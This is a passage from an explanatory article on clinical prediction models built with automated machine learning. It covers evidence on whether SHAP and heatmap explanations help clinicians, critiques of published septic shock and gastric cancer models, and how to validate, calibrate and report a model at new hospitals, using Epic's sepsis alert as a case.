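It is less clear how far this applies to tables of patient data. A clinician has to work out what a bright patch over a bone means, whereas a SHAP chart would label the longest bar "age", which should be easier to question. But old age does make pneumonia more likely, so many clinicians might find a long bar for age reasonable.

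*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used tabular data and SHAP. Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed the cases of ten real covid-19 patients, each with a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed. For every patient, they saw SHAP charts and two other kinds of explanation. They knew that some predictions were wrong, and half were. They agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 reviews, including at least 36 of the 50 where it was wrong. Clinicians with more years of experience tended to agree more often, and the three who were familiar with AI agreed less.

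The study had no group without explanations, so SHAP may not have caused the errors. Clinicians always saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built up their trust, and many of the wrong ones seem to have been borderline cases. Still, the explanations didn't prevent the errors. SHAP was also the favourite method, and the two clinicians the researchers timed averaged only 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, less than on either alternative.

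In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately dangerous, with four kinds of explanation.

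Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were also much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, so they seem to have used their own knowledge to resist at least some of the bad advice.

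This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears, because the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so studying them longer would not have exposed the error. The study is stronger evidence against using questionnaires to judge explanations. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

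In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Also showing them similar images from the model's training data as an explanation reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

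The researchers also measured "appropriate reliance", following the model when its estimate is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. Participants did this 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again too small a difference to rule out chance. Individual reactions varied widely. With explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some people's estimates became less accurate. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit from explanations, so a hospital couldn't easily choose who should receive them.

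*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that explanations helped doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays. However, all the advice in that experiment was correct, so following it blindly would have worked too.

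Two studies found signs of harm from explanations. In one, cited by Haas and colleagues, radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall but overruled the AI's mistakes less often. In the other, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments.

Explanations written by language models may help physicians judge when to be cautious. DHInsights, a health-technology news site, describes an experiment in which these explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses beyond the AI prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. This could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague or order another test.

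### The argument about false reassurance

The best-known case against relying on explanations is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that an explanation is an approximation and may misrepresent the model. Even a faithful explanation only shows what the model used, and the reader must decide whether using it made sense. People tend to assume that the model reasons as they would, so a plausible chart can increase trust without providing any evidence that the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers examine a model's overall behaviour, but think they are rarely informative about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation, which they call "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability"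 (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues).

Checking the chart is worthwhile, but a rough calculation shows that noticing nothing wrong in it doesn't prove the model is sound. Suppose 30 of 100 models contain a fault like the altered ages, and reviewers notice it as often as Kaur and colleagues' participants did, 4 times in 11. They would catch about 11 faulty models and pass the other 19, along with the 70 sound ones. About 21% of the models that passed would be faulty, compared with 30% before the review.

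Defenders of explanations reply that validation measures average performance, while doctors treat individual patients. Even a well-validated model will be wrong about some patients. Haas and colleagues argue that an explanation lets clinicians compare the basis for a prediction with their own knowledge and decide when to look more closely or overrule the model. This is a fair point about the limits of validation, but the experiments have yet to show that clinicians can reliably make these judgments with the charts available now.

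*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of a working group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists convened by the MHRA, the British regulator of medical devices. The group considers explanations crucial to safety. In its pilot study, clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy both rose with explanations of individual predictions, though the group also worried about over-reliance and recommends training. Training may help, but more seems to be needed than a short introduction like the tutorial Kaur and colleagues gave their participants or the video Bergomi and colleagues showed theirs on how to interpret each kind of explanation.

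On balance, the evidence supports the sceptics' main recommendation more than their fear that explanations do harm. In the largest trial, heatmaps slightly improved average accuracy with both the good and the biased model, but the improvement was far too small to offset the harm from the bias. Comparing the biased model's accuracy in patients over and under 80 would have exposed the problem without anyone interpreting a heatmap.

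An explanation chart is still an easy way for someone building a model to look for problems, but an unremarkable chart doesn't show that the model is sound. The check is stricter if the builder writes down beforehand which variables should matter, in which direction, and which would be suspicious. The AutoPrognosis team would presumably have listed age, and would then have had to find out why it was missing.

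## What published AutoML models show

If automated searches and explanation charts fail to catch errors, some should be visible in published AutoML models. Most papers on these models report a high AUROC, and many conclude that AutoML beat older methods, but the evidence for those conclusions is often weaker than it looks.

### What the reviews found

Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of automated machine learning*, reviewed 82 studies published by July 2022. The studies used 26 platforms. About half of the studies used tables, and half used images or other unstructured data. AutoML had the highest AUROC in 28 of 37 comparisons with other models, existing scores or clinicians. Only 21 studies gave confidence intervals. AutoML was significantly better in six of the 17 AUROC comparisons that included them. The reviewers counted a difference as significant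 only if the two intervals didn't overlap. This is a strict test, so some of the other 11 differences may also have been real.

Twenty-eight studies concluded that AutoML was superior to conventional methods, and the reviewers thought the results justified this in 11 of them. No study concluded that it was inferior, although it had the lowest AUROC in five of the 37 comparisons.

Some of the wins are also weak evidence for automation. In one kidney study, seven models from the same platform had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76, and five existing methods had 0.63 to 0.74. The platform's best model was a neural network, but its logistic regression model reached 0.75, so most of the advantage probably came from fitting new models to local patients.

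In *Automated machine learning with interpretation*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2024) found 118 healthcare studies published before September 2023 that combined automation with some form of explanation. The studies used images, free text, tables, body signals and genetic sequences, for tasks ranging from classifying cancers to checking the position of breathing tubes. But the review's definition of AutoML is broad. Only 31 of the studies automated the choice or tuning of a model, while 95 automated the creation or selection of variables.

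*Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning* (Castonguay, Hegg-Deloye and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of diabetes models. Two used fully automated pipelines and ten relied mainly on manual work, so the paper is mostly a review of ordinary machine learning. AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, but the studies predicted different outcomes, including who would keep using a digital prevention programme. Few studies tested their models on outside patients or reported calibration, and none shared its full code.

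The reviewers also rated each study's risk of bias using PROBAST, a checklist covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A high-risk rating means the methods could have distorted the results. Very high AUROCs were more common in studies with a higher risk of bias.

### A septic shock model

*Development of an automated machine learning-based prognostic prediction model* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted death within 28 days among patients who arrived at a Chinese emergency department with septic shock, a life-threatening circulatory failure caused by infection. The researchers wrote their own search program, which automated the same choices of variables, algorithm and settings as a no-code platform.

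Much of the design is careful. The final model uses age and five measurements from blood taken before treatment began, so every predictor was available in time to make the prediction. The team ran the whole search inside nested cross-validation, kept a separate test set and then applied the fixed model to later patients. The AUROC was 0.913 in cross-validation, 0.891 in the 183 test patients and 0.861 in 169 patients admitted afterwards. All of these patients came from the same hospital. The researchers call the test result an upper bound and are running a study at several hospitals.

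The death rate is harder to interpret. Of the 913 patients in the original dataset, 458 died (50%), compared with about 23% in ordinary practice. Wei and colleagues explain that their selection tended to balance deaths and survivors, and acknowledge that this weakens the calibration results. But they describe the 169 later patients as consecutive admissions, and 85 of those also died (50%), compared with the 39 or so expected at a 23% death rate. Either the team also selected the later patients by outcome, or half of the eligible patients at this hospital die and the explanation for the first group is wrong.

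If the true rate is 23%, the model overstates every patient's odds of dying by a factor of more than three. The researchers propose an alert at a predicted risk of 35%, which would mean a real risk of about 14%. In the test data, 73 of every 100 patients above that threshold died, but in ordinary practice about 45 would. The alert would prompt staff to start antibiotics within an hour. Guidelines already recommend this for everyone with septic shock, so it is unclear which decision the model would change.

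The calibration checks couldn't reveal this problem because patients in the test set had the same death rate as those in the training set. The team plotted predicted against observed risks in the test set and ran a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares the two across groups of patients. It found no significant mismatch (p = 0.915), but it can miss sizeable errors in a sample of only 183. For the later patients, the paper gives a Brier score but no calibration curve.

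Two other choices look odd. The researchers used SMOTE to balance groups that were already equal in size. They also excluded patients who stopped treatment early, although nobody can know on arrival which patients will stop.

The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, a marker of inflammation, ranked first in the SHAP chart, and haemoglobin ranked second. Wei and colleagues warn that SHAP importance isn't causal. Yet for a patient with a predicted risk of 99.6%, they conclude that "synergistic inflammation-anemia deterioration drives the extremely high mortality risk".

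### A gastric cancer model

Xue, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Development and clinical application of a postoperative complication prognosis prediction model*, also wrote their own search program. They predicted complications within 30 days of stomach cancer surgery. According to their methods, they trained the model on 815 patients at one hospital (126 with complications) and tested it on 208 patients at another (39 with complications). The AUROC was 0.958 in cross-validation and 0.938 in the test, which would be an impressive result at a second hospital.

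But the test results don't fit a test set with 39 complications. The reported sensitivity is 83.33%, but detecting 32 of 39 would give 82.1% and 33 would give 84.6%. The sensitivity, specificity, precision and accuracy all fit a test set with 150 complications and the actual 169 patients without one. The cross-validation results fit 650 complications instead of 126. The researchers report using SMOTE only on the training set, but the most likely explanation is that its artificial patients also ended up in the data used for both sets of results.

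The reported precision is 91%, meaning that 91 of every 100 patients flagged had a complication. At the real complication rate of 19%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 73%. The reported confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.917 to 0.959, is also too narrow. A standard formula based on the 39 real events gives roughly 0.88 to 0.99.

Xue and colleagues checked calibration more thoroughly than most. They report a slope of 1.08 and an intercept of −0.05, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. But if the test set really contained 150 complications, a model that is well calibrated on it would overestimate risk in the clinic. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% would have a real risk of about 21%.

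The paper contains other contradictions that a reader can find without the data:

- The abstract gives a split of 716 training and 307 test patients, which is 70% and 30% of the total and doesn't match the two hospitals.
- The table of missing values lists 8 missing muscle measurements as 3.2% and 15 missing fat-density measurements as 6.0%. Those percentages fit 250 patients, not 1,023.
- The researchers recommend body fat percentage as a cheap measure that needs no radiation, but they calculated it from CT scans.

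Body fat percentage ranked first in the SHAP analysis, and the paper calls it a "paradigm-shifting biomarker" on that basis. Four of the other seven variables also describe body size or composition, so the ranking could well change if someone retrained the model.

| | Septic shock | Gastric cancer |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, and those with the event | 913, with 458 deaths | 1,023, with 165 complications |
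| AUROC in cross-validation | 0.913 | 0.958 |
| AUROC in the test set | 0.891 | 0.938 |
| Logistic regression in the test set | 0.772 | 0.753 |
| Patients from another hospital | None | 208, according to the methods |
| Main doubt about calibration | Half the patients died | Test results fit 150 events, not 39 |
| First variable in the SHAP ranking | Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | Body fat percentage |

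Both papers show that a team that automates the search can still test on data with an unrealistic event rate, and that a paper can pass peer review with inconsistent event counts. They don't show what a clinician could do alone with a commercial platform.

### How models built by hand compare

Logistic regression scored 0.12 lower in the septic shock paper and 0.19 lower in the gastric cancer one. Differences that large are unusual. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression. According to Castonguay and colleagues' summary of that review, machine learning's apparent advantage was mostly found in studies at high risk of bias and disappeared in those at low risk.

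More recent results mostly agree. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports almost identical discrimination and calibration for logistic regression and three tree-based methods. It attributes this to the fairly simple way age and weight raise the risk of high blood pressure.

*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. The mean AUROC was 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine-learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). The studies used different patients, so the means don't show which method is better, but the wide range for machine learning is consistent with overfitting in small datasets.

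Flexible models can also outperform logistic regression on training data but not on new data. In *Machine learning model for ACLF risk in decompensated cirrhosis*, a random forest scored higher than logistic regression on the training patients (0.833 to 0.776) but lower in the validation set (0.700 to 0.724). With 108 validation patients, the second difference could easily be chance, but the random forest no longer had an advantage. *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* reports the same pattern for net benefit. XGBoost looked most useful in training, but in the test set it was worse than using no model at higher thresholds, while logistic regression remained useful.

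Some recent AutoML packages, including AutoGluon 1.6, rely on networks already trained on other tables, called tabular foundation models. Most of these comparisons didn't include such networks. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reports a pre-registered simulation of them.

Using regression doesn't guarantee a good study, however. *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* rates the analysis as high risk of bias in all 17 studies it reviews, and *Risk prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* rates all 15 of its models as high risk overall. When every study is rated high risk, the checklist can't show whether AutoML studies are any worse.

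In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) appraised ten studies on appendicitis in children, deliberately favouring stronger ones in their selection. Three reported external validation, three reported some measure of calibration and none reported net benefit. One of the ten tested how well language models write guidelines, so these measures don't apply to it. One study's random forest had an AUROC of about 0.996 in external validation. The reviewers treat this as a warning sign, partly because most of the children had already been selected for surgery. They also cite a review that rated 87% of 152 machine-learning analyses at high risk of bias.

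Researchers built a paediatric appendicitis calculator with ordinary logistic regression and tested it on 2,089 children in 11 community emergency departments, where it had an AUROC of 0.89. That is lower than many AUROCs in this literature but far more believable.

### Worse models or just more of them

No review has directly compared the quality of studies of AutoML models with studies of hand-built ones. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues judged 47 of their 82 studies (57%) to be at high or unclear risk of bias. That is lower than 87%, but different reviewers made the two sets of judgements, on different kinds of study. In the diabetes review, studies with more automation tended to have a lower risk of bias in how they handled predictors, but not necessarily in their analysis. This is plausible, because software selects variables by a fixed procedure but doesn't choose the patients or arrange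 an external test. Only two of the studies were fully automated, though, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

The typical study was already poor, and there is little evidence that automation makes it worse. The stronger worry is that automation makes poor studies quicker to produce.

Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, checked a random sample of 10,660 publications and estimated that, from 1995 to 2020, about 148,000 papers developed models and 36,000 tested one externally. Extending the trend, they projected nearly 250,000 development papers by the end of 2024. They regard this total as a lower bound because the search strategy predates the popularity of machine learning.

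AutoML can't have caused most of this growth, which accelerated from 2010. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues trace the first AutoML study in medicine to 2018 and found only 35 from 2021, whereas Arshi and colleagues estimate that regression models alone have recently accounted for about 10,000 papers a year. Nobody seems to have measured AutoML's share since 2021, though it may have risen considerably as chat assistants have made the software easier to use.

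Formulaic papers can multiply quickly once data and software are both easy to get. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) tracked publications based on 36 health datasets. Publications based on nine of these had risen well above their earlier trends. They totaled 23,005 in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Papers using MIMIC, the hospital database in which Ramadan and colleagues found so much leakage, rose 2.3-fold. Spick and colleagues suspect paper mills, which sell mass-produced manuscripts, and AI-assisted writing. They counted papers without judging each one, so the excess includes some sound research, and much of it has nothing to do with prediction models.

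An earlier study, *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, looked at papers based on NHANES, an American health survey. It found about four formulaic articles a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). Two publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, then stopped considering studies based only on that survey. Frontiers published the septic shock and gastric cancer papers, but this rule wouldn't have affected them because they used private hospital records.

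In those two papers and three others, the researchers modify a published search algorithm, call the result "improved" and use it to choose variables and settings. Xue and colleagues modified a "hike" algorithm, which they describe as inspired by the aurora, and Wei and colleagues modified one modelled on foraging foxes. *Construction of an automated machine learning-based predictive model for postoperative pulmonary complications* uses an algorithm modelled on blood-sucking leeches, *Construction of a predictive model for the efficacy of enhanced external counterpulsation* uses a "Newton's downhill" method, and *Development of a prognostic prediction model and visualization system*, a paper on nose surgery, uses an algorithm based on neural populations. Four of the five papers test their algorithm on the same 12 mathematical functions, which are unrelated to patients.

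Researchers who use this shared template put their effort where there is little to gain, though sharing a template isn't misconduct and reusing a good one would be sensible. When Wei and colleagues replaced their fox algorithm with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the test AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.872, a small gap for 183 patients. They would have learned much more from a second hospital's data.

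Other teams often can't run that test either. Only 34% of the regression papers that Arshi and colleagues examined presented the final model, and only 28% gave any information on calibration. A paper can print a regression equation, but an ensemble of several hundred trees is too large to print, so other hospitals can't find out whether it works for them unless its developers share the file.

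## Testing a model on new patients

External validation tests a finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place or period. An AutoML user can easily make the mistake of uploading another hospital's data and starting a new training run. The platform then builds a second model, whose score is not evidence of how well the first model performs.

### Running the test

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe the minimum that any prediction model needs, whether it is a regression or a neural network. For an AutoML model, the procedure looks like this:

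1. Freeze the whole pipeline, including the rules for filling in missing values, the scaling, every model in the ensemble and any cut-off.
2. Define the target patients, the place where staff will use the model and the moment of prediction.
3. Obtain data on such patients from another hospital or a later period.
4. Use code to calculate a prediction for every patient.
5. Compare the predictions with the outcomes.
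6. Decide whether to use the model, recalibrate it or discard it.

Most teams test on data they already have or can easily collect, which makes it easy to skip the second step. For example, a good result in UK Biobank would leave doubts about whether the model works for people under 40 or over 69. Moving a model to another country, or from hospitals to general practice, is a harder test than trying it in a similar hospital, because the predictors may relate differently to the outcome. *Machine Learning in Health Care* mentions a model for *Clostridium difficile* infection at two academic hospitals, where some of the strongest risk factors in one were protective in the other.

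Duke University's innovation institute puts a model through easier tests before starting a silent trial on live data, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. The model has to work on patients held back from training and, where possible, on more recent patients and those at community hospitals.

The new patients' data will have missing values. Developers rarely say what to do when a predictor is missing in practice, so testers may have to try several methods. An AutoML pipeline has an advantage if it includes its own imputation step. The tester should then let the pipeline fill in the missing values, because cleaning the data by hand would mean testing a different process from the one the clinic will use.

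The last step depends on what has gone wrong. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes two versions of a Dutch model for general practice. Among 440 patients at one hospital, they had C-statistics of 0.80 and 0.84, but sepsis was 40% to 50% more common than they predicted. This may be partly because the hospital's data used an older definition of sepsis. Recalibration can correct such an error without changing how patients are ranked by risk. At a second hospital, one C-statistic was only 0.70, which recalibration can't improve. A recalibrated model also needs checking on patients whose data weren't used to adjust it.

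### What the exported model must contain

To test an AutoML ensemble, another hospital needs:

- The fitted pipeline, including the steps that fill in missing values and rescale columns, as a file or as an online service.
- The name and version of the platform and its packages, since a saved model may not open in a later version.
- A definition of every column, with its units, its codes and when staff record it. A creatinine in mg/dL is 88 times smaller than the same result in µmol/L, and the software may accept either.
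- The meaning of the output: which event, within what time, with what cut-off, and with what correction if the training data were rebalanced.
- A few invented patients and the predictions they should receive, so that the other hospital can check the installation.
- The terms of use, including whether outsiders may publish their results.

Someone should also check the model file for patient data before sharing it, because some algorithms, such as nearest neighbours, store training records in the model. If the model runs only on a vendor's server, every hospital that wants to test it may need permission to send patient data there.

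### Measuring the predictions

Besides the C-statistic, the test needs measures of calibration. The simplest is the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio, which is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks and should ideally be 1. Of the ten imaginary patients in the first section, two developed diabetes, and the predicted risks add up to four, so the ratio is 0.5.

An average can be right while the high risks are too high and the low ones too low. The calibration slope detects this. The tester fits a logistic regression to the new patients, with the model's own prediction $\hat p$ as the only variable:

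$$\ln\frac{P(\text{event})}{1-P(\text{event})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

The slope, $\beta$, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model. For example, suppose the slope is 0.72 and patients with a predicted risk of 7% have the event 7% of the time. Then patients with a predicted risk of 50% have a real risk of 33%, and those with a predicted risk of 1% have a real risk of 1.7%. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can also be used to recalibrate the model.

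Riley and colleagues work through two examples, which fail in different ways.

| | Death within 30 days of a heart attack | Breast cancer recurrence within five years |
|---|---|---|
| New patients | 38,642 | 686 |
| C-statistic or C-index | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| O/E ratio | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Main fault | High risks are too high | Most risks are too low |

The heart attack model would pass a check of the O/E ratio alone, and the breast cancer model would pass a check of the slope alone, so Riley and colleagues recommend using both. They also recommend a calibration curve, a smooth line showing the observed risk at every level of predicted risk. Many papers instead plot ten points, one for each tenth of the patients. In the heart attack example, nine of those points lie below a predicted risk of 20%, but the worst errors are above 20%. Riley and colleagues advise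 against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which the septic shock team used, because it depends on arbitrary groups and doesn't measure the size or direction of an error.

The heart attack model could still be useful because it was accurate for predicted risks below 15%, where a doctor might be unsure whether to treat. It overstated the risks of patients whom most doctors would treat anyway.

All these measures need repeating in subgroups, such as men and women, ethnic groups and individual hospitals. A model with a good overall AUROC can have a poor one in a subgroup, as happened at the smaller campus in Feng and colleagues' head-injury study.

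### Net benefit

A clinic also needs to know whether acting on the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one. Net benefit answers this for a chosen treatment threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The threshold reflects how the clinic weighs the two kinds of error. Treating patients at a risk of 10% implies that the clinic will accept nine needless treatments for each needed one, so each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive.

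In an example with 1,000 patients, 50 will have the event. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags 40 of those 50, along with 160 patients who will not have the event. The net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160/9, or 0.022. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical version of the same model that exaggerates risks, so many more patients exceed the threshold.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
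|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |
| Follow the model | 40 | 160 | 0.022 |
| Follow the model with exaggerated risks | 48 | 500 | −0.008 |

A net benefit of 0.022 is equivalent to finding 22 true cases in every 1,000 patients without treating anyone needlessly. The version that exaggerates risk catches more cases and could have the same AUROC, but the clinic would do better not to use it.

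Clinicians and patients should choose the threshold, or a range of thresholds, before anyone sees the results. A decision curve then plots net benefit across the range. In Riley and colleagues' breast cancer example, at thresholds below 38%, the model was no better than treating everyone. That would rule it out for a cheap and harmless treatment, which would have a low threshold. The net benefit estimate also needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.022 is roughly 0.010 to 0.035.

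### How many patients the test needs

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. That is a reasonable first guess, but the right number depends on the model and what the test has to establish.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the formulas. For the O/E ratio, the standard error on the log scale is

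$$SE\left(\ln\frac{O}{E}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

where $p$ is the share of patients who have the event and $n$ is the number of patients. If 5% have the event and the tester wants a standard error of 0.1, then $n = 0.95/(0.05 \times 0.01) = 1{,}900$, including 95 patients with the event. For a perfectly calibrated model, the 95% confidence interval would then run from 0.82 to 1.22. In other words, the test could not distinguish a true event rate of 4.1% from one of 6.1%.

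The other measures need different sample sizes. The table uses Whittle and colleagues' formulas, with the same 5% event rate and a C-statistic of 0.80. The sample size for the slope also assumes that predicted log-odds follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the event.

| What the test estimates | Margin of error | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | ±0.05 | 1,600 | 80 |
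| O/E ratio | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1,900 | 95 |
| Calibration slope | ±0.15 | 3,200 | 160 |
| Sensitivity of 80% at a cut-off | ±5 points | 4,900 | 246 |
| O/E ratio in a subgroup of one patient in ten | 0.82 to 1.22 | 19,000 | 950 |

Estimating the slope takes more patients because it depends on the spread of predictions. When an event is rare, most predictions are low and close together, and relatively few patients show whether the higher ones are right. Checking subgroups also takes more patients because each subgroup needs its own sample. With 1,900 patients in total, a subgroup made up of one in ten patients would contain about ten events, and its O/E ratio could range from 0.54 to 1.86 by chance.

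In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate the sample size needed to validate a covid-19 model for hospital patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. They needed 347 patients to estimate the C-statistic, 423 for the O/E ratio and 949 for the calibration slope. The 949 patients include 408 events, far more than the usual rule requires. They also simulated 100 validations of this model with only 100 patients each. Although the model was perfectly calibrated in the simulation, patients with a predicted risk of 90% appeared to have a real risk of anywhere from about 60% to 100%, depending on the validation.

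Many published tests are too small by this standard. The second hospital in the gastric cancer paper had 39 patients with complications, so even a perfect model could have had an O/E ratio anywhere from 0.75 to 1.33 there. The free package pmvalsampsize does these calculations in one line of R, Stata or Python, and an AutoML platform could easily include it.

### What happens at other hospitals

Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of the models (15%) were tested at a hospital that hadn't contributed to their development, though the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% a few years later.

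AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals. For a model that starts at 0.85, this is about a tenth of its advantage over chance (0.5). Almost half of the results fell by more than 0.05, and the worst fell by 0.391. About one in 20 rose by more than 0.05, probably because the new patients were easier to rank by risk.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that had done best in internal validation, which probably inflated some of the starting scores. Many of the tests also relied on the same two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, which appeared in 83% of the validated studies and supplied all the data in 43%. The review compared only AUROCs, so it can't show how many models still ranked patients well but lost their calibration, as the Dutch sepsis model did at its first hospital.

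### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the medical record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis alert, which hundreds of hospitals switched on. The alert's model was a form of logistic regression, so its later problems were not caused by a complicated algorithm.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Staff had already given most of the alerted patients with sepsis antibiotics in time, which leaves 183 cases where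 the alert could have helped, or one for every 38 alerted patients.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis and its onset, which differed from his team's. He doesn't think Epic miscalculated. The company had counted patients billed for sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it had partly learned to recognise sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Internal validation would not have exposed this, because the same definition applied to the patients used for testing.

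A model that performs badly in one test may perform well in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external tests of the same model.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment.

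| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. But the cut-offs don't transfer between sites. Michigan misses 40% of sepsis cases at a cut-off of 14, and would miss well over 40% if it used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35. The highest AUROCs came from the sites where sepsis was rarest. Half of the visits to MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, so many of its patients were probably mildly ill and easy for the model to rank as low risk.

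The result also depends on how soon sepsis must follow a high score for the score to count as correct. When Wong and colleagues set the limit at four hours, staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally and suppress repeated alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model.

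### What to report

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that any paper on a prediction model should report. Many, such as dates and eligibility criteria, are familiar to anyone who has written a medical paper. An AutoML user is more likely to miss items about steps that the software took automatically.

| Item | What an AutoML user has to find out and write down |
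|---|---|
| Sample size (10) | A justification for both development and testing; a platform's minimum number of rows isn't one |
| Model building (12c) | Which algorithms and settings the platform searched, and how it chose the winner |
| Class imbalance (13) | Whether a rebalancing option was on, and what corrected the risks afterwards |
| Output (15) | Whether the model gives a probability or a yes/no answer, and the reason for any cut-off |
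| Numbers (21) | Patients and events in training, tuning and testing |
| Full model (22) | A formula, file or service that lets outsiders make predictions, and any restrictions on it |
| Practical use (27a and 27b) | What to do about missing or poor-quality inputs, and how much expertise the user needs |

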